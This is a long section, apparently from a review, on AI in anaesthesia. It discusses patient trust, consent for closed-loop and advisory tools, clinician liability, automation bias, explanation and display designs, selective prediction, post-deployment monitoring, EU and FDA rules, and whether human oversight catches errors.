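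Of the 199 patients who rated their health as very poor, 55.8% had a negative view of AI, compared with 6.6% of those who rated it as very good. This matters for anaesthesia because the sickest patients are the most likely to have the invasive monitoring that hypotension warnings usually depend on. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of healthcare may explain some of the difference, in which case these patients may be wary of new treatments generally.

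About half of the respondents came from radiology departments, and the questions mainly concerned diagnosis and AI in general, so the answers don't show whether patients would let AI control their propofol. A survey described in *The OR black box in urology* is more relevant because it concerned surgery, though it covered the surgeon's work rather than the anaesthetist's. More than half of the 316 urology patients had confidence in AI-assisted surgery, with more confidence for simple steps than for complex ones, and informed consent was among the points they rated highest.

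### Whether disclosure changes trust

Experiments outside anaesthesia suggest that how patients learn about AI affects their reaction. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of facial surgery, summarises earlier findings that patients accepted AI-based care more readily when physicians endorsed and explained it. They reacted badly when nobody had told them AI was being used, or when its output conflicted with the clinician's judgement.

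Replacing the doctor in the consent conversation is a more drastic step. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 374 participants judged a surgical consent process led by the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or a generative AI system. The share who strongly agreed that the process was satisfactory was 88.7% for the surgeon, 81.7% for the junior doctor and 45.5% for the AI. This is a reason to keep a person in the conversation, but it is weak evidence of how patients would react if that person mentioned that a monitor uses AI.

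Changes in trust are also a doubtful basis for deciding whether hospitals should disclose their use of AI. Suppose that telling patients about a tool lowers their trust in the anaesthetist by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while trust falls by 30 points among patients who aren't told but find out later. If one in ten finds out, average trust falls by 3 points without disclosure and by 5 points with it. The drop is smaller without disclosure only because nine in ten patients don't know something that would have lowered their trust.

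### The case for and against specific consent

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Consent for anaesthesia 2026* (2026), the judgment has changed how doctors seek consent. Under this test, the possibility that a closed loop will respond to a false reading could be a material risk, although the presence of AI is not a risk in itself.

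Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) draw the line at who makes the decision. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, an ethical and legal analysis for Switzerland, they argue that patients do not normally need to consent to software that only informs a doctor. They apply this rule to several tools used in anaesthesia:

| Tool | Separate consent? | Role of the software |
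|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Yes | Sets the dose |
| SEDASYS | Yes | Sets the dose |
| Depth-of-anaesthesia monitor | No | Informs the anaesthetist |
| Pain-response monitor | No | Informs the anaesthetist |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | No | Informs the anaesthetist |

The rule is easy to apply but incomplete, as Shaw and colleagues' own examples show. They would require consent when an AI predicts a future heart rhythm disorder from a normal heart tracing, because the doctor cannot verify the prediction. But an anaesthetist cannot verify a hypotension warning when it appears either. It may be better to distinguish the two cases by their consequences, since the heart prediction could lead to lifelong anticoagulants and the warning to a single dose of ephedrine. The table also shows that a patient has as much reason to care about a pump that follows a fixed formula as about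 one that follows a learned policy, so whether a device uses AI is not really the issue.

People who want specific consent for all AI can appeal to respect for the patient's choice. A patient may not want a machine involved in her care, regardless of the statistics, and she cannot object once she is asleep. Opponents can reply that she doesn't choose the ventilator or the blood pressure monitor, and that the anaesthetist could not offer a choice about every device in the room. This reply works for a monitor but is weaker for a closed-loop system, because the anaesthetist could offer manual control instead.

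Opponents also worry that explaining software would overload the conversation and leave less time to discuss aspiration, nerve damage or the patient's own fears. Supporters can answer that disclosure need not be long. For a closed loop, the anaesthetist could say that a machine will adjust the drug, that she will watch it and can take over, and that she could control the drug by hand instead. Further details can go in a leaflet.

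Shaw and colleagues point out that a patient who just agrees to "AI" has not made an informed choice. She needs to know what it could do to her and who is in charge, but not how the model works, just as she doesn't need to know how propofol acts on the brain. Even that can take some explaining. The Health Research Authority's *Assessing patients’ knowledge of anaesthetists and anaesthesia* mentions earlier UK studies in which only 50% to 67% of patients knew that anaesthetists are qualified doctors, so telling patients that an anaesthetist is supervising may reassure them less than the speaker expects.

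Consent also implies that the patient can refuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* notes that current systems do not always let patients decline AI, particularly in urgent cases. If the hospital cannot switch a tool off, asking for permission would be misleading, and it would be more honest to tell the patient that the tool is in use.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion. In their white paper for the UK, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, they argue that doctors already use many tools without mentioning them, and that a patient could worry if told that the clinician and the AI disagreed. But the clinician may have her own reasons for not mentioning a disagreement. Lawton and colleagues partly address this weakness by asking regulators and hospitals for guidance on how to use the discretion. Members of the public consulted by NHS North East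 and North Cumbria wanted healthcare to be open about how it uses AI, and wanted doctors to be involved in all decisions.

On balance, specific consent is justified when software sets the dose, adds a material risk or replaces a choice the patient could otherwise make. For advisory tools, a general statement in the hospital's patient information and an honest answer to any question should be enough. On privacy, Shaw and colleagues note that patients may have a right to know, and to opt out, if the hospital sends their data to an outside company, even when the software only gives advice.

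### When the chatbot, the risk score and the anaesthetist disagree

The 68-year-old woman who needs a shoulder operation could face all these problems at once. Suppose she has severe lung disease and her hospital is in England. Her chatbot recommends a nerve block at the side of the neck without a general anaesthetic, to protect her lungs. The hospital's risk score shows a high chance of an intensive care stay, and an on-screen message suggests postponing surgery. The anaesthetist recommends going ahead with a light general anaesthetic and a different block, nearer the shoulder.

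The chatbot's advice sounds sensible but leaves out that a block at the side of the neck often weakens half of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle. This patient could then struggle to breathe while awake. The anaesthetist should ask what the patient typed before explaining this. A strong fear of losing consciousness, for example, would be a reason to reconsider the options, even though the chatbot's plan was unsafe.

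The risk score estimates how likely the patient is to need intensive care. It does not compare anaesthetics, so it may be right even if the anaesthetist's plan is the best one available. The anaesthetist should check whether the score used current information, such as a recent lung test, and then consider whether waiting would help. If treatment could improve the patient's breathing in a month, postponing the operation makes sense. If her lungs will not improve further, the useful response to a high score is to book a bed with closer monitoring.

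The anaesthetist decides which anaesthetics she can safely offer, and the patient decides whether to accept one. Neither program has authority over either decision. In English law, a patient with the capacity to decide can refuse treatment for any reason, but cannot oblige a doctor to give an anaesthetic that the doctor considers unsuitable. If the patient and anaesthetist cannot agree, they can ask another anaesthetist for a second opinion.

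The anaesthetist should tell the patient that the score was high, what it measures, and why she still recommends surgery. This is material information under *Montgomery* because a reasonable patient would want to know about a high chance of needing intensive care, whether the estimate came from software or a colleague. Interviews about predicting risk before knee replacement, in *Patients’ Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, suggest that patients can use such an estimate. Some saw the AI as a second opinion, but they regarded the decision as one they shared with the surgeon.

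The record should contain the score and when it appeared, any wrong or outdated input, the options discussed, the reason for departing from the suggestion, and the patient's decision. It should also name the person who will book the bed. A note containing only "AI score reviewed" would not help the next clinician or explain the decision later.

### How fear of blame changes the decision

Lawton and colleagues studied disagreements like this in simulated consultations about diabetes and caesarean section, not anaesthesia. NHS clinicians saw actors playing patients and used mock AI tools. Some tools recommended a treatment, while others only supplied information. Clinicians and actors widely agreed that the clinician would be liable if something went wrong. Lawton and colleagues call a doctor in this position a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults in a system she did not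 design.

In English law, a doctor is not negligent in her choice of treatment if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it. This standard, the *Bolam* test, protects an anaesthetist who overrides an AI for good reasons. But she still has to give those reasons when a lawyer asks why she ignored the warning. Lawton and colleagues therefore expect some clinicians to accept AI advice that they consider second-best but defensible.

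An invented example shows how this can harm patients. An anaesthetist believes that serious harm will follow the AI's plan in 3% of cases and her own plan in 2%. If harm occurs, she expects a 20% chance of blame if she followed the AI and a 50% chance if she overrode it. Following the AI therefore lowers her overall chance of blame from 1% (0.02 × 0.50) to 0.6% (0.03 × 0.20), even though she believes its plan will harm more patients.

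Fear of blame can also lead an anaesthetist to reject the AI's plan when it is the safer one. Suppose the AI's plan carries a 2% risk of harm and hers carries 3%, but if harm occurs she expects to be blamed 60% of the time for trusting the machine and 30% of the time for trusting herself. Her own plan then gives her the lower chance of blame, at 0.9% against 1.2%. She may also avoid opening the AI's score so that no disagreement is on record. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians who find a tool burdensome will switch it off.

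They propose limiting AI tools to supplying information until the UK reforms its product liability law, which they consider hard to apply to AI. They report that the European Union has updated its rules but that the changes do not apply in the UK. Reform would make it easier to hold a manufacturer responsible for a faulty product, but it would not remove clinicians' fear, because they would still have to defend their own part in the decision. Supplying information without a recommendation does not avoid the problem entirely either, because a displayed risk of 40% can be as awkward to justify disregarding as an instruction.

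The study recorded what people expected a court to do, but no court has ruled on these consultations. It was funded by the MPS Foundation, which has links to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, so clinicians' liability was a natural concern. Patients also seem to expect doctors to answer for AI. In a radiology survey, *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed.

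### How an error travels through summaries and handovers

An anaesthetist may also rely on AI without knowing it, if a colleague used it to write a summary. Suppose the woman's record includes a scanned letter from another hospital describing great difficulty placing her breathing tube in 2019. The software cannot read the scan. It finds an operation in 2019 with no complication listed, and writes that she had an uneventful general anaesthetic.

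A nurse copies this sentence into the preoperative assessment. The anaesthetist reads both documents, sees that they agree and plans a routine airway. She tells the colleague who covers her break that there are no airway concerns. The claim has now appeared three times, and each repetition looks like confirmation, although nobody has gone back to the letter.

The summary leaves out the difficult airway and describes an uneventful anaesthetic, which is invented. A suspicious reader can check the invented statement by looking for its source, but nothing in the summary points to the omission. To find it, she has to read the original record or ask the patient, which is often quicker. The patient may remember a sore throat, a chipped tooth or a warning to tell future anaesthetists, but someone has to ask her before she is anaesthetised.

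Several readers offer less protection than their number suggests if they rely on one another to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries omit something serious, and each of three readers has a 50% chance of noticing an omission when checking the record. If all three check independently, two or three omissions will get past them (20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5). If only the first reader checks and the others trust her, ten will get through.

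A low error rate can be misleading if researchers count errors per sentence rather than per summary. If 1% of sentences contained errors, and these occurred independently, about 26% of 30-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). Most might be trivial, such as a wrong date for a minor operation, so for a study to be useful, researchers would need to grade each error by the harm it could cause. They would also need to apply the same test to summaries written by clinicians, who leave things out too, and track which errors affect the patient's treatment.

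In the Kenyan primary care study described earlier, more than half of the LLM's harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. These were treatment recommendations rather than summaries, but the finding shows that a clinician's review does not reliably keep harmful content out of the notes that the next person reads.

Colleagues who take over a patient also need to hear about the AI. If an anaesthetist has ignored three hypotension warnings because the arterial line was damped, her replacement should know that she ignored them and why. Otherwise he may respond to a fourth warning by giving a drug the patient does not need. If he learns that she ignored the warnings but not why, he may dismiss a true one after somebody has fixed the line.

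## Interface and workflow designs that change reliance

Designers can change how clinicians use an AI system without changing the model, by choosing where and when its advice appears, what explanation comes with it and when to withhold it. A useful design makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If a design only makes them more sceptical, it reduces commission errors but increases under-reliance.

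### Where and when advice appears

An alert in a separate window gives a busy anaesthetist one more place to look and one more number to interpret, so she may overlook or dismiss it. Warner and colleagues suggest replacing the separate probability with a coloured flag among the vital signs, or showing a short written prompt at a natural pause in the case. In their example, the prompt warns that the risk of bleeding is rising and suggests an early blood test so that the laboratory can prepare for a transfusion. They offer both designs as examples for researchers to test.

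A flag may make a 30% risk and a 60% risk look the same, even though they may justify different drugs under the threshold rule. A prompt that waits for a pause suits a risk that builds over an hour, but it comes too late for a fall in blood pressure five minutes away if the next pause is in six minutes.

The wording of AI output can also change reliance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review covering several specialties, cites a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more when it gave a recommendation than when it only described its finding. Clinicians would therefore probably act on "consider an early blood test" more often than on "bleeding risk is rising", whether or not the warning was correct.

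*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder operations, argues that constant colouring may clutter the surgeon's view and that a prompt at a decision point may be easier to use. It also recommends marking inferred structures differently from visible ones and letting the surgeon hide the colours. These suggestions are untested, but they could be applied to software that colours scans during nerve blocks. The software could draw a dotted outline around inferred structures, and the anaesthetist could hide the colours to check the plain scan before moving the needle.

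### Visual Patient

Visual Patient, the best-tested new display in anaesthesia, turns the ordinary monitor readings into an animated figure. According to *Improving Visual-Patient-Avatar Design Prior to Its Clinical Release*, the figure turns purple when oxygen is low, pulses strongly when blood pressure is high and closes its eyes when brain activity is low. The display is meant to reduce the effort of working out the patient's condition from many numbers. It is not an AI adviser and makes no recommendation that a clinician could wrongly follow.

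In *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues (2022) tested whether the figure changed where people looked. Teams of one doctor and one nurse managed three ten-minute emergencies, each with a different screen: the usual numbers and waves, the figure alone, or both side by side. The team leader wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable recordings of 99 of the 156 simulations. The researchers, who had developed the figure, expected it to reduce the time spent looking at the monitor, but they found no significant difference.

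When both displays were available, leaders looked at the conventional half for a median of 24.3 seconds and at the figure for 6.8 seconds. The figure may be quicker to read, or leaders may have trusted the numbers they knew, since they were all using the figure for the first time. Ljubenovic and colleagues also cite an earlier report that the figure helped teams in simulated emergencies identify the cause sooner. That would be a real benefit for understanding measurements rather than for judging advice.

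Eye tracking showed that leaders looked at the monitor for a median of only 30 seconds in ten minutes, but in about 200 separate fixations. The proposed coloured flag would therefore have many chances to be noticed if it appeared among the vital signs, whereas on another screen it would have to compete for the leaders' remaining time.

In *Using Visual Patient to Show Vital Sign Predictions*, Malorgio, Henckert and colleagues (2023) studied using the figure to display forecasts. Showing forecasts makes the figure more like AI advice and creates a new risk of misunderstanding. A purple figure could mean that oxygen is low now or that the software expects it to fall, and these situations require different responses.

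### What anaesthetists gained from Prescience

Explanations are meant to help an anaesthetist see why a program has warned her. One system that provides them is Prescience, which predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen). Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018). The results here come from their 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*.

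Prescience, trained on records from two hospitals, estimates how far the odds of hypoxaemia differ from normal and splits the estimate into contributions from the patient's features. In one example, a high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, small breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other features combined by 1.2. The resulting odds are 2.4 times normal.

Five anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations and estimated the risk, with Prescience's help in about half of the tasks. They made 198 predictions at the start of an operation and 523 during one. The scores below again range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

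| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoxaemia at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Hypoxaemia in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists improved substantially, but the explanation may have contributed nothing. They always saw it together with the risk estimate, so they could have improved just as much by moving their own answers towards the estimate. The researchers would have needed a third condition that showed the estimate alone to separate the two effects.

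The last column gives another reason for doubt. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, their own was more likely to be worse than better. The explanations evidently did not give them enough help in recognising when the model was wrong.

The study also included only five anaesthetists. The researchers calculated their P values (below 0.0001 for both gains) by resampling the cases, so these values give little indication of how other anaesthetists would respond. Their estimate that Prescience could help doctors anticipate another 2.4 million episodes a year in the United States assumes that the gain seen with recordings would carry over to a working theatre. They call for trials during live operations to test this.

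### Why an explanation can persuade without helping

An explanation helps a clinician detect errors only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations seem convincing 90% of the time, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. After reading a convincing explanation, the anaesthetist should still be 80% confident in the advice. If the explanation makes her more confident than that, it has misled her.

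Now suppose the explanation seems convincing for 90% of right advice but only 30% of wrong advice. In 100 cases, she would see 72 convincing explanations of right advice and 6 of wrong advice, so a convincing one would raise her confidence to 92%. An unconvincing one would lower it to 36%, because the advice would be right in only 8 of the 22 cases with unconvincing explanations. This explanation is useful because it gives her a reason to treat some advice differently.

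Prescience's explanations could reveal some errors. If the main reason for a warning is small breaths, the anaesthetist can check whether the breathing circuit has a leak near the sensor. But the explanations can include only data the model receives. If an important fact is missing, such as a drug that nobody has recorded, every reason shown may be true of the patient and the estimate may still be badly wrong.

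A list of reasons can also suggest the wrong treatment, because it shows what moved the model's estimate rather than what would change the patient's condition. Lundberg and colleagues found that the model's predicted risk of hypoxaemia rose at high levels of inhaled oxygen. They suggest that confounding could explain this, presumably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble. An anaesthetist who read "high oxygen" as a cause and turned it down could bring on the hypoxaemia she was trying to prevent.

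Explanations likewise failed to protect clinicians from bad advice in the intensive care and diagnostic experiments described earlier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations.

Displaying the AI's certainty has the same weakness. *Factors influencing the effectiveness* describes one study in which displaying certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. In another, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Displaying certainty is safe only if the system rarely gives wrong advice with high certainty.

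### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may stop looking for evidence against it. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes a remedy in which she records her opinion before seeing the AI's prediction, then records whether she has changed her mind. The juniors in the Guangdong study followed a similar procedure. Health Education England drew the idea from interviews and published research but did not measure its effect. It also warns that clinicians may wrongly reject advice that arrives after they have made up their minds.

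*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* supports the remedy with an experiment outside medicine. Researchers randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it or without it. Half of the advice was misleading, and the trainees who judged first were less susceptible to it. They also committed to an answer and had a separate review stage, so the order alone may not explain the result.

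In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians did no better when they judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion. They scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

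The results are easier to reconcile if the best order depends on how good the advice is. The AI in the diagnosis trial scored 87% alone, well above unaided clinicians, so a procedure that made them rely on it more would usually help. The trainee teachers received misleading advice half the time and would benefit from relying on it less. A hospital therefore needs to know how its tool compares with its own staff before it chooses an order.

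Another option is to show advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this outside medicine. Participants kept their right answers 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted them, but accepted right advice only 59% of the time when their own answers were wrong. In the earlier formula, *w* was 0.16 and *r* was 0.59. Overall performance did not differ significantly between this and the other way of presenting the advice.

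This design also gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Participants were wrong at first in about 26% of the cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with 11% of those in which it was right. No advice appeared in that 26%, and an anaesthetist could easily mistake its absence for confirmation.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right in each case. It could then show the AI's advice first if the AI was more likely to be right, or ask for the person's answer first if the person was. In an experiment in which 293 members of the public predicted people's incomes, this method and two related ones led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, particularly when the AI was wrong.

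The drawback is that the system needs a model of each user. Ma and colleagues built each model from a small set of that person's decisions on problems with known answers. The problems anaesthetists face rarely have such clear answers, and their accuracy may change when they are tired.

In a preoperative clinic, writing a plan before consulting PEACH would take a minute or two. An anaesthetist treating a fall in blood pressure shouldn't have to type one, but she could say aloud what she thinks the cause is before she opens the screen of supporting measurements. This would take seconds and let a colleague notice if she changed her mind. Researchers would need to test whether it reduced errors.

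### Systems that withhold uncertain advice

Selective prediction aims to reduce automation bias by hiding AI advice that is likely to be wrong. Developers often evaluate it in simulations that assume clinicians will decide as if they had no AI when advice is hidden. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The 259 American hospital clinicians in their study treated hypothetical patients who were not under anaesthesia.

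The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and instead displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions that the system classed as potentially harmful, about 11% of which were correct.

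| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments without AI and 42 when the AI deferred to them. They had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may still have read it that way, or that the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily.

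The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste might explain part of the increase. This does not affect the comparison between the two AI groups. Missed treatment rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 among the others. However, these clinicians also differed from the others in age, sex and profession, and the study was too small to test the difference.

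The experiment favoured selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which advice to hide. A real system would have to estimate when its advice is wrong, so it would show some wrong advice and hide more of the right advice.

The absence of a warning is even more ambiguous during an anaesthetic. If no hypotension warning appears, it could mean that the risk is low, that the program cannot read the pressure wave, that somebody has muted the program or that a cable has come loose. An anaesthetist who is used to warnings may assume that the risk is low.

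A missing prediction may even be a sign of danger, because a system is most likely to withhold predictions for unusual patients. Suppose low blood pressure follows 50 of 1,000 moments. The system gives no prediction at 100 of the 1,000, and low blood pressure follows 15 of those. The risk when there is no prediction is 15%, compared with about 4% at the other 900 moments. An anaesthetist who relaxed whenever the system gave no prediction would be less watchful when the risk was higher.

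A safer display would show why the prediction is missing, for example "No prediction: poor arterial signal", and sound a brief tone when it disappears. The message would give the anaesthetist something to check. But the clinicians in the experiment also had a clear message, so designers would have to test whether this one worked. Each tone would also add to the alarms in theatre.

### Training with planted failures

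Training can prepare clinicians for errors that a display does not prevent. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong recommendations. It also recommends that clinicians pause and reconsider whenever the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The article is about sepsis and does not report any test of this training.

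Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough to change how they rely on it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness* cites studies in which teaching did not change clinicians' trust, and others in which greater knowledge of AI either did not affect their decisions or made them worse. Practice with realistic errors might work better because trainees would practise checking the AI's output. For instance, they could compare an AI's anaesthetic plan with a patient record that mentions a narrowed heart valve.

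Planted failures can also make trainees too distrustful of the AI. If it is wrong in half of the simulated cases but only 5% of real ones, trainees may learn to reject advice that would help their patients. Instructors should include many cases where the AI is right, tell trainees how often the real system fails, and score them on both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

An anaesthetist who supervises a closed loop also needs to practise taking over. In a drill, an instructor could loosen an electrode on a mannequin without warning, and the anaesthetist would have to notice the problem, switch to manual control and choose a dose. The case for such drills is based on the out-of-the-loop problem, not on trials showing that they work. In a department of 60 anaesthetists, two half-hour drills each per year would take 60 hours of their time, plus the instructors' time.

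### Monitoring after deployment

An AI system can change after clinicians have learned how far to trust it. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. They also describe a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time. Clinicians who trust such a model appropriately at first may trust it too much a few years later.

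Sebin and Sebin recommend tracking how often clinicians override the system, how often they accept its errors and how long they take to verify its output. Warner and colleagues point out that hospitals could record override rates and response times with the tools they already have. These two measures are the easiest to collect, but they can miss a serious change.

Suppose a hospital reviews 200 recommendations each quarter and finds 160 right and 40 wrong. In the first quarter, clinicians reject 20 of the right ones and 32 of the wrong ones, an override rate of 26%. A year later, they reject 20 right ones and 24 wrong ones, a rate of 22%. The override rate has hardly changed, but clinicians now follow 16 wrong recommendations instead of 8. With numbers this small, chance could explain the increase, so the hospital should review the cases before blaming automation bias.

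This kind of monitoring takes a lot of work because someone has to judge whether each recommendation was right. A hospital could limit the work by reviewing a random sample plus every case in which a patient came to harm. It should also record the software version to tell whether a change followed an update.

### What a good trial would record

A trial of any of these designs needs more than an acceptance rate and a list of complications:

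| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the advice was right | Separates commission errors from appropriate reliance |
| The clinician's initial decision | Shows whether the advice changed her mind |
| Her final decision, including the dose | Reveals partial acceptance |
| Time from advice to action | Shows whether checking delays treatment |
| Workload, and attention to other tasks | Shows whether the design draws her away from the patient |
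| The patient's outcome | Shows whether better decisions helped |

Researchers have to define correct advice before the trial starts. Chen and colleagues note that guidelines recommend keeping mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but anaesthetists often give a vasopressor only after the pressure has fallen below that level. Judges could therefore disagree about whether advice to give it earlier is correct or unnecessary. They should agree on a rule and apply it without knowing what the clinician did.

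*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used a before-and-after design with 50 physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made a plan and then used AI advice. But asking for an initial decision is one of the designs under test, and if every participant has to make one, the trial cannot measure how clinicians behave when the AI's answer comes first. A separate group without AI solves this by showing what similar clinicians would have decided unaided.

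A trial's ability to detect a change in reliance on wrong advice depends more on the number of errors in the advice than on the number of cases. If a new design lowered the rate at which clinicians abandon a right answer for wrong advice from 40% to 25%, a trial would need about 150 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the decisions were all independent. Only decisions where the clinician was right before seeing wrong advice would count. With three planted errors per person, each group would need at least 50 anaesthetists, and more in practice because some would already be wrong before they saw the advice.

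Deliberately giving clinicians dangerous advice during real operations would be unethical, so this part of the trial should take place in a simulator. Warner and colleagues recommend structured interviews afterwards to reconstruct which cues led a clinician to disagree with the AI. A second trial, in real operations, could then test whether the better design reduces harm.

### What the rules require

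Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

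These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need independent assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices. Device law continues to apply in the meantime.

The duty to support awareness is weak protection by itself, because AI training did not fully protect physicians from planted errors in the trial described earlier. The duties to make the system easy to override and stop are more concrete, and a manufacturer could test in a simulator whether its system meets them.

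Under American law, decision-support software for clinicians can fall outside the FDA's device rules if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyses signals and ScanNav analyses images, so neither qualifies. A text-based adviser that cites its protocols might qualify.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, treats urgent decisions as a particular concern because a clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The experiments on explanations suggest that she may not check the advice even when she has time. Software could therefore meet the legal condition without making its errors any easier to catch.

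### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Both sets of rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, an arrangement often called a "human in the loop". The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives a rough measure of how well this works. A machine that acted automatically on the potentially harmful predictions would have been right only about 11% of the time. Clinicians who saw those predictions made the correct treatment decision 50% of the time, so they stopped many errors, but without the AI they would have been correct 62% of the time.

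A person can also make good advice worse. In the Prescience study, anaesthetists with the model's help predicted hypoxaemia less well than the model alone. Human review therefore needs evidence of benefit, like any other safeguard. The result does not justify removing anaesthetists, because an average over recorded cases is a poor guide to rare faults, such as a loose electrode, that a person at the bedside could recognise.

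Sebin and Sebin cite recent work arguing that oversight requires enough knowledge to judge the output, enough attention to think about it, the authority to reject it and a real opportunity to intervene. A junior anaesthetist alone at night could lack all four. She may not know what the program measures, she may be busy changing a syringe, a protocol may require her to treat every alert, and the closed-loop system may give extra propofol before she can intervene.

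Training can give the anaesthetist the knowledge she needs to supervise the system, fewer false alerts can free her attention, and a written policy can let her override the system without asking permission. In a closed-loop system, limiting how fast the dose can rise would give her time to act. Before relying on her supervision, a hospital should run a takeover drill to check that she corrects the dose before a real patient would have been harmed.
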